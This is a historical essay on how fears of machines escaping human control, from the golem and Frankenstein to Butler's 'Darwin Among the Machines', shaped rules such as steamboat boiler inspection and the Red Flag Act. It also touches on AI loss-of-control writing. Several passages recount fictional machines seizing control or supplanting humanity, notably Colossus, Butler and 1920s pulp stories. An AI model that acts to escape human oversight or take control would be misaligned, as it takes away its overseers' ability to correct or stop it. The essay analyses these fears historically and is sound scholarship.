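# Fears of uncontrollable machines and their influence on AI governance: a history

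## What it means to lose control of a machine, and how a story can affect a rule

In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, says in its opening recital that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", and it cites Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague (a clay servant in Jewish legend) and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Fear of machines that escape their makers is much older than the computer. It appears in legend, fiction, political theory and engineering, and now also in AI governance, which consists of the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence.

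Some of these fears followed real events, such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems, and others came from books and films. Lawmakers, engineers and campaigners have drawn on both. It is easier to claim that a story shaped a law than to show that it did, which requires deciding what would count as evidence that the story made a difference. Whether the law then dealt with the right danger is also a hard question, and the answer depends on what people lose when they lose control of a machine.

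### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of a person's aims, whereas in everyday speech control is something a person has over a thing. Under this definition, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone wants. The goal has to be within reach, so nobody is in control of travelling faster than light or of winning a fair lottery. It also can't be something that would happen by itself, so humanity does not control the sunrise.

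A person or an organisation needs a control loop to reach a goal in a changing world. They sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then sense again to see what changed as a result. A thermostat wired to a heater is a simple example. The idea of a control loop owes much to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s.

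Chin and colleagues use a truck driver to show how such a loop can break. Sensing fails when the sun is directly ahead and the driver cannot see the road. The decision is at fault when the driver sees ice on the road but still drives at the full legal speed. The driver may also see the danger and rightly decide to brake, but brake a moment too late or find that the brakes do not work. The crashes might look much the same from the roadside, but a sun visor could help prevent only the first.

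Automated vehicles can fail at the same points. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Chin and colleagues recount that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its driving system had not correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

Besides a working loop, the system needs the capacity to handle the range of conditions it meets. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Even a heater in perfect order cannot keep an office at 20°C if a blizzard draws heat out faster than the heater can supply it. The people and machines that do parts of the job also need goals that fit the overall goal. And whoever is in charge has to be able to change the goal when circumstances change, like a traveller who books a later flight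 when traffic blocks the road to the airport.

Control also exists at different levels. A delivery company does not steer its trucks, but it still controls its deliveries as long as the parcels reliably arrive. So nobody can answer the question "have we lost control?" without knowing who "we" are and which goal is at stake.

Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They cite many authors who describe AI escaping human oversight without explaining what control the humans had before. In 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that loss of control had no definition anyone could act on and proposed sorting cases by severity and persistence, but they too left control undefined. This omission makes it easy to miss a step in the argument. People who lose control of an AI system may also lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply, but writers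 need to show how the first loss would lead to the second. The second can also happen without any machine taking charge. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence is less able to do its work.

The complaint seems fair, but the new definition is broad enough to also cover a comatose patient, a deadlocked parliament and a burnt-out heater. A narrower definition is more useful for a history of machines: people lose control of a system when they can no longer set goals for it, see what it is doing, or change or stop it in time. Timing matters because an off switch that takes a minute to reach doesn't help with a machine that does its damage in a second.

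### Winner and the idea of runaway technology

People can also believe that they have lost control, and that belief has its own history. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) treated it as a theme in political thought. He wanted to know why so many sober people, including the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, wrote as if technology followed its own course regardless of human wishes. He admitted that the notion was "patently bizarre" on the surface.

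Winner argued that something can seem out of control only to people who expected to control it. In the West, he argued, people expected control because they believed that they understood what they had made, that they firmly controlled it, and that tools were neutral, good or bad only according to their use. He thought modern technology had weakened all three beliefs. Most people cannot repair the devices they live among, and specialists know little outside their own field. Weapons programmes and power networks seem to expand on their own. A tool, once in place, makes some purposes easier to pursue and crowds out others, so its users adjust their aims to what it can do.

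One of Winner's cases dates from 1 August 1914. Germany had begun to mobilise for a war on two fronts when Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west, and Moltke replied that he could not. A single army corps filled 140 trains, with as many again for its supplies, and the arrangements had taken a year to prepare. But the historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner took the story, found evidence that the army could have stopped. If she was right, the Kaiser lost control partly because Moltke, whom he relied on, told him the army could not be stopped.

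Winner quotes roughly this worry from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy, as an objection to his own approach. Melman wrote that picturing humanity in the grip of "a Frankenstein weapons system" severely limits people's ability to do anything about it. He preferred to identify the top decision-makers and how they exercised control. Winner granted that the criticism made sense, but he kept to his subject because he thought the more usual ways of discussing politics passed over real questions about large technical systems. The 1914 case supports both men, because the timetable and Moltke each constrained the Kaiser.

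Winner's reading of *Frankenstein* avoids Melman's objection because it puts a person back at the centre. In the films, as he retells them, an assistant steals a criminal's brain, the creature goes on a rampage, and the townspeople kill it. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein runs from his laboratory soon after the creature opens its eyes. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, and later demands that he do his duty by it. Winner used "Frankenstein's problem" to describe makers who release something powerful and neglect its place in human life. A filmgoer may conclude that nobody should build such a thing, but a reader of the novel has reason to ask what its builder owed to it and to everyone else.

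### Framing, and four recurring images

Communication scholars call this kind of difference framing. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". Framing promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what to do. In the example of the truck on the ice, a police officer may describe a reckless driver, and the natural remedy is a fine. A union official may point to the bonus the company pays for fast delivery, and the remedy is then to change the pay scheme. Both descriptions can be true, but each leaves out the other's remedy.

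Stories supply ready-made ways of thinking about machines, and four images recur often enough to be worth naming. This grouping is provisional and made for this history; the writers discussed so far do not use it.

| Image | What people picture | Remedy they tend to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mechanism | A sealed device whose workings its users cannot see, and to which they attribute special powers | Inspection |
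| Rebellious machine | A made being that turns against its maker | Restraint or prohibition |
| Literal-minded servant | A helper that does exactly what it was told, with results nobody wanted | Better instructions, with a way to stop |
| Dependence | People who rely on machines so heavily that they can no longer do without them | Keeping human skills alive |

In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe watched a celebrated chess-playing automaton and concluded that a man was hiding inside. The mechanism was hidden, and a look inside the cabinet would have settled the matter. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and has its inventor locked up. The obvious lesson is that nobody should have given it control of the missiles. Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to fetching water and cannot make it stop. He needs the word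 that stops it far more than he needs a ban. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground, feeble in body and mind, while a machine supplies everything, so a ban would come too late for them.

The remedies act on different parts of the loop. Inspection improves what people can sense. Better instructions help them set goals, and a stop command lets them intervene. People who keep up their skills can still decide and act for themselves. Restraint limits the damage if the other remedies fail, and prohibition removes the system and any benefits it provided.

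One remedy can also be ineffective without another. An inspector may find the fault but have no power to correct it. A stop command is little use to people who cannot live through the stoppage, so dependence may be the most serious of the four, though it is the least dramatic on film. Winner wrote that people whose existence rests on systems they neither understand nor control "are not at liberty to change those systems". Near the end of his book, he reluctantly sketched three maxims: technical systems should be intelligible to non-experts, they should be easy to alter, and those that create more dependency should count as inferior.

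Some real failures fit none of the images well. The Uber vehicle in Tempe failed to recognise a pedestrian, which was neither a revolt nor an order carried out too literally. People looking for a monster or a badly worded wish can overlook an ordinary malfunction.

### From a picture to an institution

A frame can belong to a single speech, but a "sociotechnical imaginary" is a lasting, shared picture of the future that institutions act on and governments build into their plans. The Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff introduced the term and developed it with Sang-Hyun Kim. The case studies collected in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015) range from nuclear power in Austria to stem cell research in Korea. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne note in *Shaping the future* that the 2009 version of the term concerned how national science and technology projects fit a country's idea of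 itself, while the 2015 version covers "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" more generally.

Imaginaries are less explicit than frames and less tied to one issue, and they have more to do with power. According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, governments use imagined futures to justify spending on research, then cite the resulting advances as proof that they are serving the public good.

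Jasanoff's colleagues apply the concept to frightening futures too, although the word "desirable" is an awkward fit for a history of fears. *Methodological Pointers*, from the same program, describes *Frankenstein* as the most famous case of an artistic vision that became part of a widely shared imaginary, and mentions the later coinage "Frankenfoods" as a sign of its continuing influence.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applied the idea to AI risk by comparing three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, wants development halted or strictly regulated worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the source of nearly everything good and doesn't want regulators to interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first and defends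 the right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev read Andreessen as linking his critics to outdated tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator, so both opponents and supporters of regulation now use the old stories.

Their comparison shows how neatly a picture of the future can fit a policy, but showing that a government adopted a policy because of the picture would require a different kind of evidence. They chose one text for each camp and conclude only that such narratives "have the potential" to enter policy-making. Their method partly explains this caution. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, interpretive comparison is not necessarily meant to establish causal connections that hold across cases.

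### Grades of influence

Such evidence comes in four grades. The weakest is resemblance, where a rule looks like something in a story. The "off switch" in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text would fit many robot plots, but people also have practical reasons, independent of fiction, to want to stop dangerous machinery. Resemblance is still worth recording because much of an imaginary is unstated, and a historian who accepted only written references would miss the stories that everybody had absorbed without mentioning them.

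When a document cites a story, a resemblance between the two is less likely to be a coincidence. Members of the European Parliament plainly had Frankenstein's monster in mind when they named it in their resolution, but they may have meant it as decoration. The same resolution calls for human control over intelligent machines "at all times", and the citation does not show whether that clause would have read differently if the drafters had left the monster out.

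Testimony from a decision-maker that a book or film prompted a choice can help show whether the story was a reason for the decision or only an illustration of it. But such testimony can be unreliable, because people misremember, enjoy a good anecdote, and sometimes benefit from the story they tell. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, spoke at his Nuremberg trial of the destruction that "unleashed technology" would bring, and in his memoirs he used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejected that excuse, although he took the idea of runaway technology more seriously than most.

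The strongest grade of evidence is an effect that someone has traced or measured, which guards against sincere but mistaken witnesses. A historian traces an effect through the drafts, checking what the text contained before the story came up, who raised the story, what changed afterwards, and what else might explain the change. An experimenter shows the story to some people and not to others, and compares their views. Both compare what happened with what would have happened without the story. Even then, the result may be narrower than the claim. For example, showing that a film changed volunteers' opinions does not show that it changed a statute.

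These grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the influence. A story may have mattered a great deal even if the only evidence is that the rule resembles it. The grades also don't measure whether the rule was any good. A legislature may fund the right repair because a film frightened it, or respond to a well-documented accident by fixing the wrong part of the loop.

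## Legends, automata, machine breaking and steam boilers, to 1852

### The golem and the word on its forehead

In legend, the golem of Prague served Rabbi Judah Loew, a real scholar who led the city's Jewish community and died in 1609. Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008) points out that neither Loew nor his contemporaries nor his disciples mentioned a golem in their writings. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, traced the earliest known version of the story to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn, published 225 years after Loew's death. The golem of Prague, which the European Parliament cited in 2017, therefore appeared in writing after Frankenstein's monster.

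Golem traditions are older than the stories about Loew. In the Middle Ages, Jewish mystics in southern Germany tried to animate figures of clay or dust by combining Hebrew letters. According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, they hoped to come closer to God and cared more about the procedure than about what a golem might do afterwards.

By the seventeenth century, the golem of legend did housework and had become dangerous. On the Main Line's *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) summarises a letter printed in 1674 about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland. The maker brings the golem to life by writing *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. To stop it, he rubs out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". But the golem keeps growing, and Elijah's grew too tall for him to reach its forehead. He ordered it to bend down and take off his boots, erased the letter, and died when the heavy body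 fell on him.

Elijah's descendant Jacob Emden told a gentler version in the eighteenth century, translated in Leiman's *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (2007). In it, the rabbi feared that the growing golem would destroy the universe, so he pulled the name of God from its forehead. The golem scarred his face before it crumbled to dust.

In the Prague story, the golem becomes dangerous when its maker misses a routine step. In the version told in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, the rabbi animates the golem with a slip of paper bearing God's name and takes the paper out for every Sabbath. One week he forgets or comes too late, and the golem goes into a frenzy until the rabbi tricks it and removes the slip. He promises never to make another. Leopold Weisel's 1847 version became the standard one for about sixty years. Storytellers did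 not turn the servant into a protector of the ghetto until the early twentieth century.

These differences matter when people use the legend as a model for AI. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) describes the golem as a conditionally obedient protector subject to explicit human override. This description combines the protector from twentieth-century versions with the means of shutdown from seventeenth-century ones. It also makes the override sound safer than it was in the Chelm legend, where the rabbi had a working stop command from the first day but waited until he could use it only by standing underneath the golem, which was fatal.

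### The chess player and its inspections

Unlike the golem, the chess-playing Turk was a real object, and audiences on two continents examined it. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it to impress the Empress Maria Theresa and first showed it in 1770. A wooden figure in a turban sat at a maple chest three and a half feet long, with a chessboard fixed on top. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the doors of the chest, held up a candle to show the machinery and turned the whole thing round so that everyone could see the back. He then closed the doors and wound the machine with a key. The Turk beat nearly everyone who played it.

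A person hidden in the chest operated the Turk. American Heritage's *Échec!* explains how this worked during the American tour of Johann Maelzel, the showman who had bought the Turk from Kempelen's son. While the doors were open, the operator stayed out of sight by moving past sliding partitions and shifting the machinery. Once Maelzel had closed the doors, the operator rolled into the main compartment on a small stool mounted on rails and lit a candle.

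The chessmen contained magnets, and a metal disc hung on a lever under each square of the Turk's board. When someone lifted a piece, the disc beneath it dropped, and when they put the piece down on another square, the disc there rose. The operator copied the move onto a small board with pegged pieces. To reply, the operator put the tip of a metal rod into a hole in the small board. The rod ran up through the Turk's left arm, so the wooden hand moved to the matching square above. Twisting the rod closed the hand's fingers on the piece.

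Maelzel chose the Turk's games as carefully as he staged the inspection. In New York in 1826 his operator was a beginner, so he advertised only endgames. He took them from a book of positions in which the player who moved first would almost always win, and the Turk always moved first. A local player, Greco, protested that full games were the only fair test. Maelzel put him off until a stronger operator, William Schlumberger, arrived from Europe. In 1827 two boys in Baltimore climbed onto a shed roof after a show and saw Schlumberger rise sweating from the cabinet. A newspaper printed the story, Maelzel denied it, and the Turk went on performing.

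Edgar Allan Poe watched the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836 that it could not be a "pure machine". His best evidence came from the figure's small movements. It shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious. Poe reasoned that an inventor imitating thought would have saved those gestures for hard positions. A hidden player, however, would be too busy in a hard position to work the levers. Poe also noticed that the figure's shoulder moved about two seconds before its arm. If the opponent took back a move at that instant, the arm stayed where it was, even when Maelzel had his back turned. Poe concluded that someone other than Maelzel was watching the opponent's board. But the magnetic discs showed the operator only the Turk's own board, so Poe may have embellished the observation or missed a signal.

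Poe's more general arguments were worse. In the first half of his essay, reproduced in batgirl's *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, he compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He argued that a machine could calculate, because each step of a calculation follows inevitably from the one before, but could never play chess, because no move dictates the next. He also claimed that a true chess machine "would always win", because the principle that let it win one game would extend to all of them. Library of America (2018) calls this an overconfidence in the invincibility of logic-based technologies. Chess computers later disproved both arguments by playing according to fixed rules and, for decades, often losing.

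The Turk shows the risk of relying on inspection. Maelzel let customers inspect the machine before every game, and again afterwards if they wanted, and many left surer than before that no person was inside. But they could not choose when to look, and a single glance into the chest during play would have revealed the person inside.

### The apprentice and the abandoned creature

Goethe took the plot of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) from Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century. The apprentice enchants his broom to fill a bath while his master is out, then finds he has forgotten the word that ends the spell. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and fetch water, so it comes twice as fast. The master comes home and sends the broom back to its corner.

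Norbert Wiener would later use the poem to warn about machines that carry out orders literally. It suits that warning because the broom does only what the apprentice told it to do. But the master uses the same spell safely. The apprentice's mistake was to start something he did not know how to stop, and he made things worse with the axe because he did not understand what he was hitting. A cautious reader might therefore conclude that the operator needs a rule, rather than the broom.

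*Frankenstein* (1818) is about a maker, Victor Frankenstein, whose fault in Winner's reading is neglect. A long conversation in the Alps supports this reading. In it, the creature offers to be mild and docile if Victor will do his part. It wants a place in human society, from which people have driven it with blows. Resilience's *Frankenstein* (2017) quotes Victor's admission that for the first time he "felt what the duties of a creator towards his creature were".

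Neglect explains the first disaster well, but the second half of the novel complicates that reading. Victor agrees to build the creature a companion, then tears the unfinished body apart because he fears that the pair will have children and endanger the human race. The creature takes revenge by murdering Victor's closest friend and then his bride. This time Victor has considered the consequences, and Mary Shelley never reveals whether he was right. The book can therefore support both people who want makers to take responsibility and people who want them to stop.

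In most early stage versions of Frankenstein, as Resilience notes, the creature growled and groaned but did not speak. James Whale's 1931 film kept to that convention, so its audiences, like those in the theatre, did not hear the creature's side of the story.

Politicians used the story early, though not about machines. In March 1824 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, told the House of Commons that freeing enslaved people in the West Indies at once would be like raising up the creature in a recent romance, which had a man's strength but no moral guidance. Canning cited the story himself, so the link is stronger than a resemblance. But the government had already committed itself to gradual change in 1823. The novel gave him a vivid way to defend that policy, and his comparison cast enslaved people as monsters.

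### What the Luddites wanted

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke into workshops and mills at night and smashed machines. They signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. "Luddite" now means someone who hates new technology. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) calls this a misnomer because the workers' protest was more about class than technology, and the stocking frames they broke had been around since the 1600s.

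The trouble began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters worked on frames every day, many of them rented from the hosiers who bought their stockings. The knitters complained that hosiers had cut their rates and paid them in goods instead of money. They also objected to employers who took on workers without an apprenticeship, and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth, which came apart and ruined the trade's reputation. They often broke the frames of hosiers who underpaid and spared those of hosiers who kept to the customary terms.

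In Yorkshire the machines themselves mattered more. The croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that could do the same work with far fewer men. Economists were already arguing over whether machinery would replace labour, and many distinguished its short-run effects from its long-run effects. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) reports that real wages in Britain did not rise until perhaps the middle of the nineteenth century. A cropper who lost his trade in 1812 was therefore quite likely to die before his family benefited from the general improvement.

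In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime to destroy stocking or lace frames. Previously the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords, arguing that the workmen might have gone back to their trades in peace if anyone had held proper meetings early on and weighed the grievances of both the men and their masters.

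In the same year, the knitters' leader Gravener Henson lobbied Parliament for a roughly similar law, on the quality of goods and on payment in kind. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it.

The government also sent thousands of troops into the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three for murdering a mill owner and the others for attacking a mill or for robberies, so even the best-known executions were not carried out under the new Act. The machine breaking died down, but it is hard to say how much the death penalty contributed, because troops, informers, better trade and some wage concessions were also having an effect. The death penalty did nothing about rates, payment in goods or cut-ups.

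### Boilers that burst

Steamboats made the American interior reachable, but a number of their boilers exploded. Boats on the western rivers mostly used high-pressure engines, which were light and cheap. If the water in the boiler fell too low, the fire overheated and weakened the exposed iron. Some engineers held down the safety valve to gain speed. Owners bought thin or badly made boiler plates, which neither passengers nor crew could detect by looking.

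Congress considered a bill after an explosion in New York harbour in 1824 but did not pass it. In 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed at least fifty people. That year the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee to find out why boilers exploded, and the Treasury paid for its apparatus. Historians often call this payment the first federal grant for technical research.

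Several theories about explosions circulated at the time, and some made them seem beyond anyone's control. According to one, red-hot iron broke steam down into hydrogen, which then blew up. The committee built a small boiler with glass windows to watch the water. They threw water onto red-hot metal and found no explosive gas. They then slowly raised the pressure in iron and copper vessels until these burst, which showed that ordinary pressure was enough to cause a violent explosion. They also tested a popular safety device, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt and release the steam if the boiler grew too hot. Under pressure, the parts of the alloy that melted first oozed out, and the rest needed a higher temperature to melt, so the plug could fail to release the steam when the boiler overheated.

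In 1836 the committee reported that explosions had preventable causes and attached a draft law requiring regular inspections and pressure tests. Congress acted only after more disasters, including the explosion of the *Moselle* at Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed about 150 people. The Act it passed that July was much weaker than the committee's draft. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but prescribed no test. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and the owners paid the inspection fees. Boats had to carry "experienced and skilful" engineers, but the Act did not define the phrase. Its severest provisions applied after an accident had happened. Negligence that caused a death became manslaughter, and a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the defence could prove otherwise.

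The Act of 1838 treated explosions chiefly as the result of men's carelessness. Between 1841 and 1848, some 70 explosions killed about 625 people. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

After another run of disasters, Congress passed a second Act in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test the boilers of passenger steamers every year by filling them with cold water and pumping it to one and a half times the working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak plate leaks or splits in the test without exploding. The Act capped the working pressure of high-pressure boilers at 110 pounds per square inch and set standards for the iron. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could take away. Nine supervising inspectors, on government salaries, oversaw the local ones and met each year to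 agree on common rules. These measures came close to a complete control loop, because people could check the state of the boiler with gauges and tests, knew what pressure to stay under, and could act in time through valves and trained engineers.

Historians usually put the number of people killed by steamboat explosions at about 1,150 from 1848 to 1852 and about 220 from 1854 to 1858, a drop of roughly four-fifths.

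The law probably caused much of the fall, but not all of it. The years before 1852 were unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. Builders were learning, and towards the end of the decade railways were taking passengers off the rivers. Many of the earlier counts came from newspapers and later ones from inspectors, so the two sets may not match exactly. But river traffic stayed heavy for most of the 1850s, so a shortage of passengers can't explain so large a fall. Freight boats, ferries and tugs, which the Act exempted, kept exploding, and Congress brought most of them under inspection in 1871.

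Inspection had limits even where it applied. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a steamboat with a legal capacity of 376, blew up near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard. Most were Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons, and well over a thousand people died. Inspectors had passed the boilers earlier that month, but a mechanic had hurriedly patched a leaking one a few days before the explosion.

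### Two laws, and the stories around them

The British Act of 1812 protected machines from attack, while the American Act of 1852 protected steamboat travellers from explosions. Both responded to real damage, but they differed partly because of whose losses the legislators recognised. Hosiers lost frames, which were property that Parliament could price. Knitters lost income and standing in their trade, which the Lords declined to treat as a matter for law. Steamboat explosions killed travellers of every class, and members of Congress also travelled by steamboat.

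Objections based on property rights also almost prevented boiler regulation in the United States. In 1852 Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey asked whether a man's property was still his own once a federal officer controlled it. Congress passed the inspection law despite such objections, after about 36 years of explosions. The Franklin Institute had helped the law's supporters by showing what went wrong inside a boiler and what an inspector should measure. The Luddites' complaint could be understood without experiments, but they had no vote and were breaking the law.

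Neither Act refers to a legend or a novel, and *Frankenstein* could not have influenced the law that made frame-breaking a capital crime, which Parliament passed six years before the novel appeared. Byron's connection to both is only biographical. He spoke against the bill in 1812, and in 1816 he hosted the gathering near Geneva where Mary Shelley began her book. The one invented figure who clearly mattered was Ned Ludd, whose story was about people who broke ordinary machines. His name on the letters let scattered bands in several counties pose as a single army, which alarmed the authorities.

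Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice is the closest match for the boilers, since licensing keeps people from starting what they cannot stop, but this is only a resemblance. By 1852 Congress had the casualty lists, an engineering report and fourteen years' experience of a failed law, which are enough to explain what it did.

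## Evolving machines and fictional robots, 1863 to 1942

On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler asked what would become of the human race if machines in general kept improving, a broader concern than that of the Luddites, who had fought particular machines and employers.

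### Butler's argument

Butler's first premise was that machines developed much faster than living things. Plants and animals had hardly changed in the time it had taken people to get from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat.

His second premise was that people drive this improvement. Which kinds of machine survive depends on what people find useful, rather than on natural selection as it does among animals. People also give machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humans. And more people every day spend their working lives fueling and repairing machines.

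The third premise was mutual dependence. Machines cannot yet reproduce without human help, and people rely on machines for countless benefits.

Butler concluded that machines would eventually rule the world. People would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, and the machines would probably treat them kindly. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

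The last step of Butler's argument is clever because it doesn't require the machines to be malicious, or even intelligent. But it treats being unable to give something up as being ruled by it. People in 1863 couldn't give up wheat either, and they weren't ruled by it. Butler needed a reason to think that people would keep improving machines even when doing so harmed them.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines exploit people's preference for material over spiritual interests. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes this as humans and machines evolving together under market pressure. Nobody has to choose the overall result, because every manufacturer has a reason to make the next machine better.

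### The 271-year rule

Butler's *Erewhon* describes a remote country that once had railways and has given them up. Centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor argued in print that machines would supplant humanity, and a civil war followed. The professor first wanted to destroy all machines but conceded that without any of them people would die out within six weeks. The country then destroyed all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less, a cutoff reached through "a series of compromises", and banned further inventions. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats inventors the same way it treats people with typhus.

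The oddly exact number came from a dispute over a type of mangle, a machine washerwomen used to press linen. The two sides argued for several years before ruling it dangerous and setting the limit just far enough back to ban it. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, points out that taking in washing was one of the few ways a poor Victorian could stay out of the workhouse, and reads the detail as a comment on the Poor Law. He also finds in it a eugenic vision that Butler shared, but this reading is weaker because it rests mainly on parallels from other books, including a character in Dickens.

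Whatever Butler meant by the mangle, the episode shows a weakness in any rule based on a date. A machine's age is easy to check but is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The Erewhonians had to decide what to do about the mangle first and then choose a cutoff date to match.

Butler said he had not meant the theory seriously. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought he was mocking Darwin. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He explained that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler hinted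 at this target with the phrase "specious misuse of analogy" but did not name it.

Butler had a motive for saying so, since he admired Darwin and did not want to offend him. But he had also argued the other side in a second newspaper article, which treated machines as extensions of the human body that made people stronger and changed the surroundings in which people evolved. In 1901 he recalled that this view had led him to a later theory of evolution, which he still thought sound. It seems he did not expect machines to take over but took the comparison between machines and living things seriously. Later writers borrowed the idea of a machine takeover, usually without the humor.

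### A man with a red flag

Butler published an enlarged version of his letter in London on 1 July 1865. The same month, Parliament passed the Locomotive Act, which governed steam engines on ordinary roads, but there is no sign that his article influenced it.

The Act required at least three people to work each engine. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers of horses, and signal the engine driver when to stop. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns and villages, down from ten and five under an Act of 1861.

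These rules made a complete control loop. The walker saw a horse before the engine reached it and signalled to the driver, who was going slowly enough to stop. The arrangement was expensive, but it suited a heavy engine on a road full of animals that might bolt.

The law suited light motor cars much less well. In 1878 Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag and reduced the distance the walker had to keep ahead of the vehicle to twenty yards. In 1896 it stopped requiring a walker for vehicles under three tons and allowed them to travel at up to fourteen miles an hour, a limit the Local Government Board cut to twelve. Motorists celebrated with a drive from London to Brighton. People often call the 1896 change the repeal of the "Red Flag Act", though heavier engines remained under stricter rules.

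Historians disagree about why Parliament was so strict in 1865. A popular account blames railway companies and coach owners who wanted to suppress a competitor. Other historians give more weight to the engines themselves, which damaged roads that local people paid to mend, threw out smoke and sparks, and frightened horses. Both explanations may be partly right, but the text of the Act fits the second better, because the walker's duties mostly concern horses. Parliament cannot have meant to hold back the motor car, which Karl Benz did not patent until 1886. The Act hampered early motorists only because it stayed in force after the machines had changed.

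### Machines that make machines

Others had written about machines reproducing before Butler. Taylor and Dorin's survey of early writing on machines that both copy themselves and evolve begins with Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds "machines making machines" mysterious and awe-inspiring. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine boats that could breed. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on the subject, suggests that Gray's may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology.

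Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, made the most technical proposal in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine whose brain was a large set of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned at the same time, the machine would join them with a loose band, and each repetition would tighten the band. Eventually, turning one wheel would turn the other, much as the smell of smoke makes a person think of fire. Marshall added that such a machine might make others like itself with slight variations, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest, so natural selection would work on machines too. Few people knew of the talk because it was not published until 1994.

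In 1879 the novelist George Eliot wrote a short dialogue in which machines come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, putting the less skilled out of work first and the most intellectual last. In the end machines fill the planet and do everything people did, including making speeches, but nothing on it is conscious. Butler thought she had copied him, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* argues that she knew enough science to have reached the idea on her own.

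American magazines spread the theme in the 1920s and 1930s. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines that design their own offspring replace humanity. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and machines live as partners until aliens invade, and the only survivors are the machines that defeat the aliens. In 1935 Campbell wrote about a machine that meets every need of a human-like race, sees them become helpless, and leaves so that they have to learn to look after themselves.

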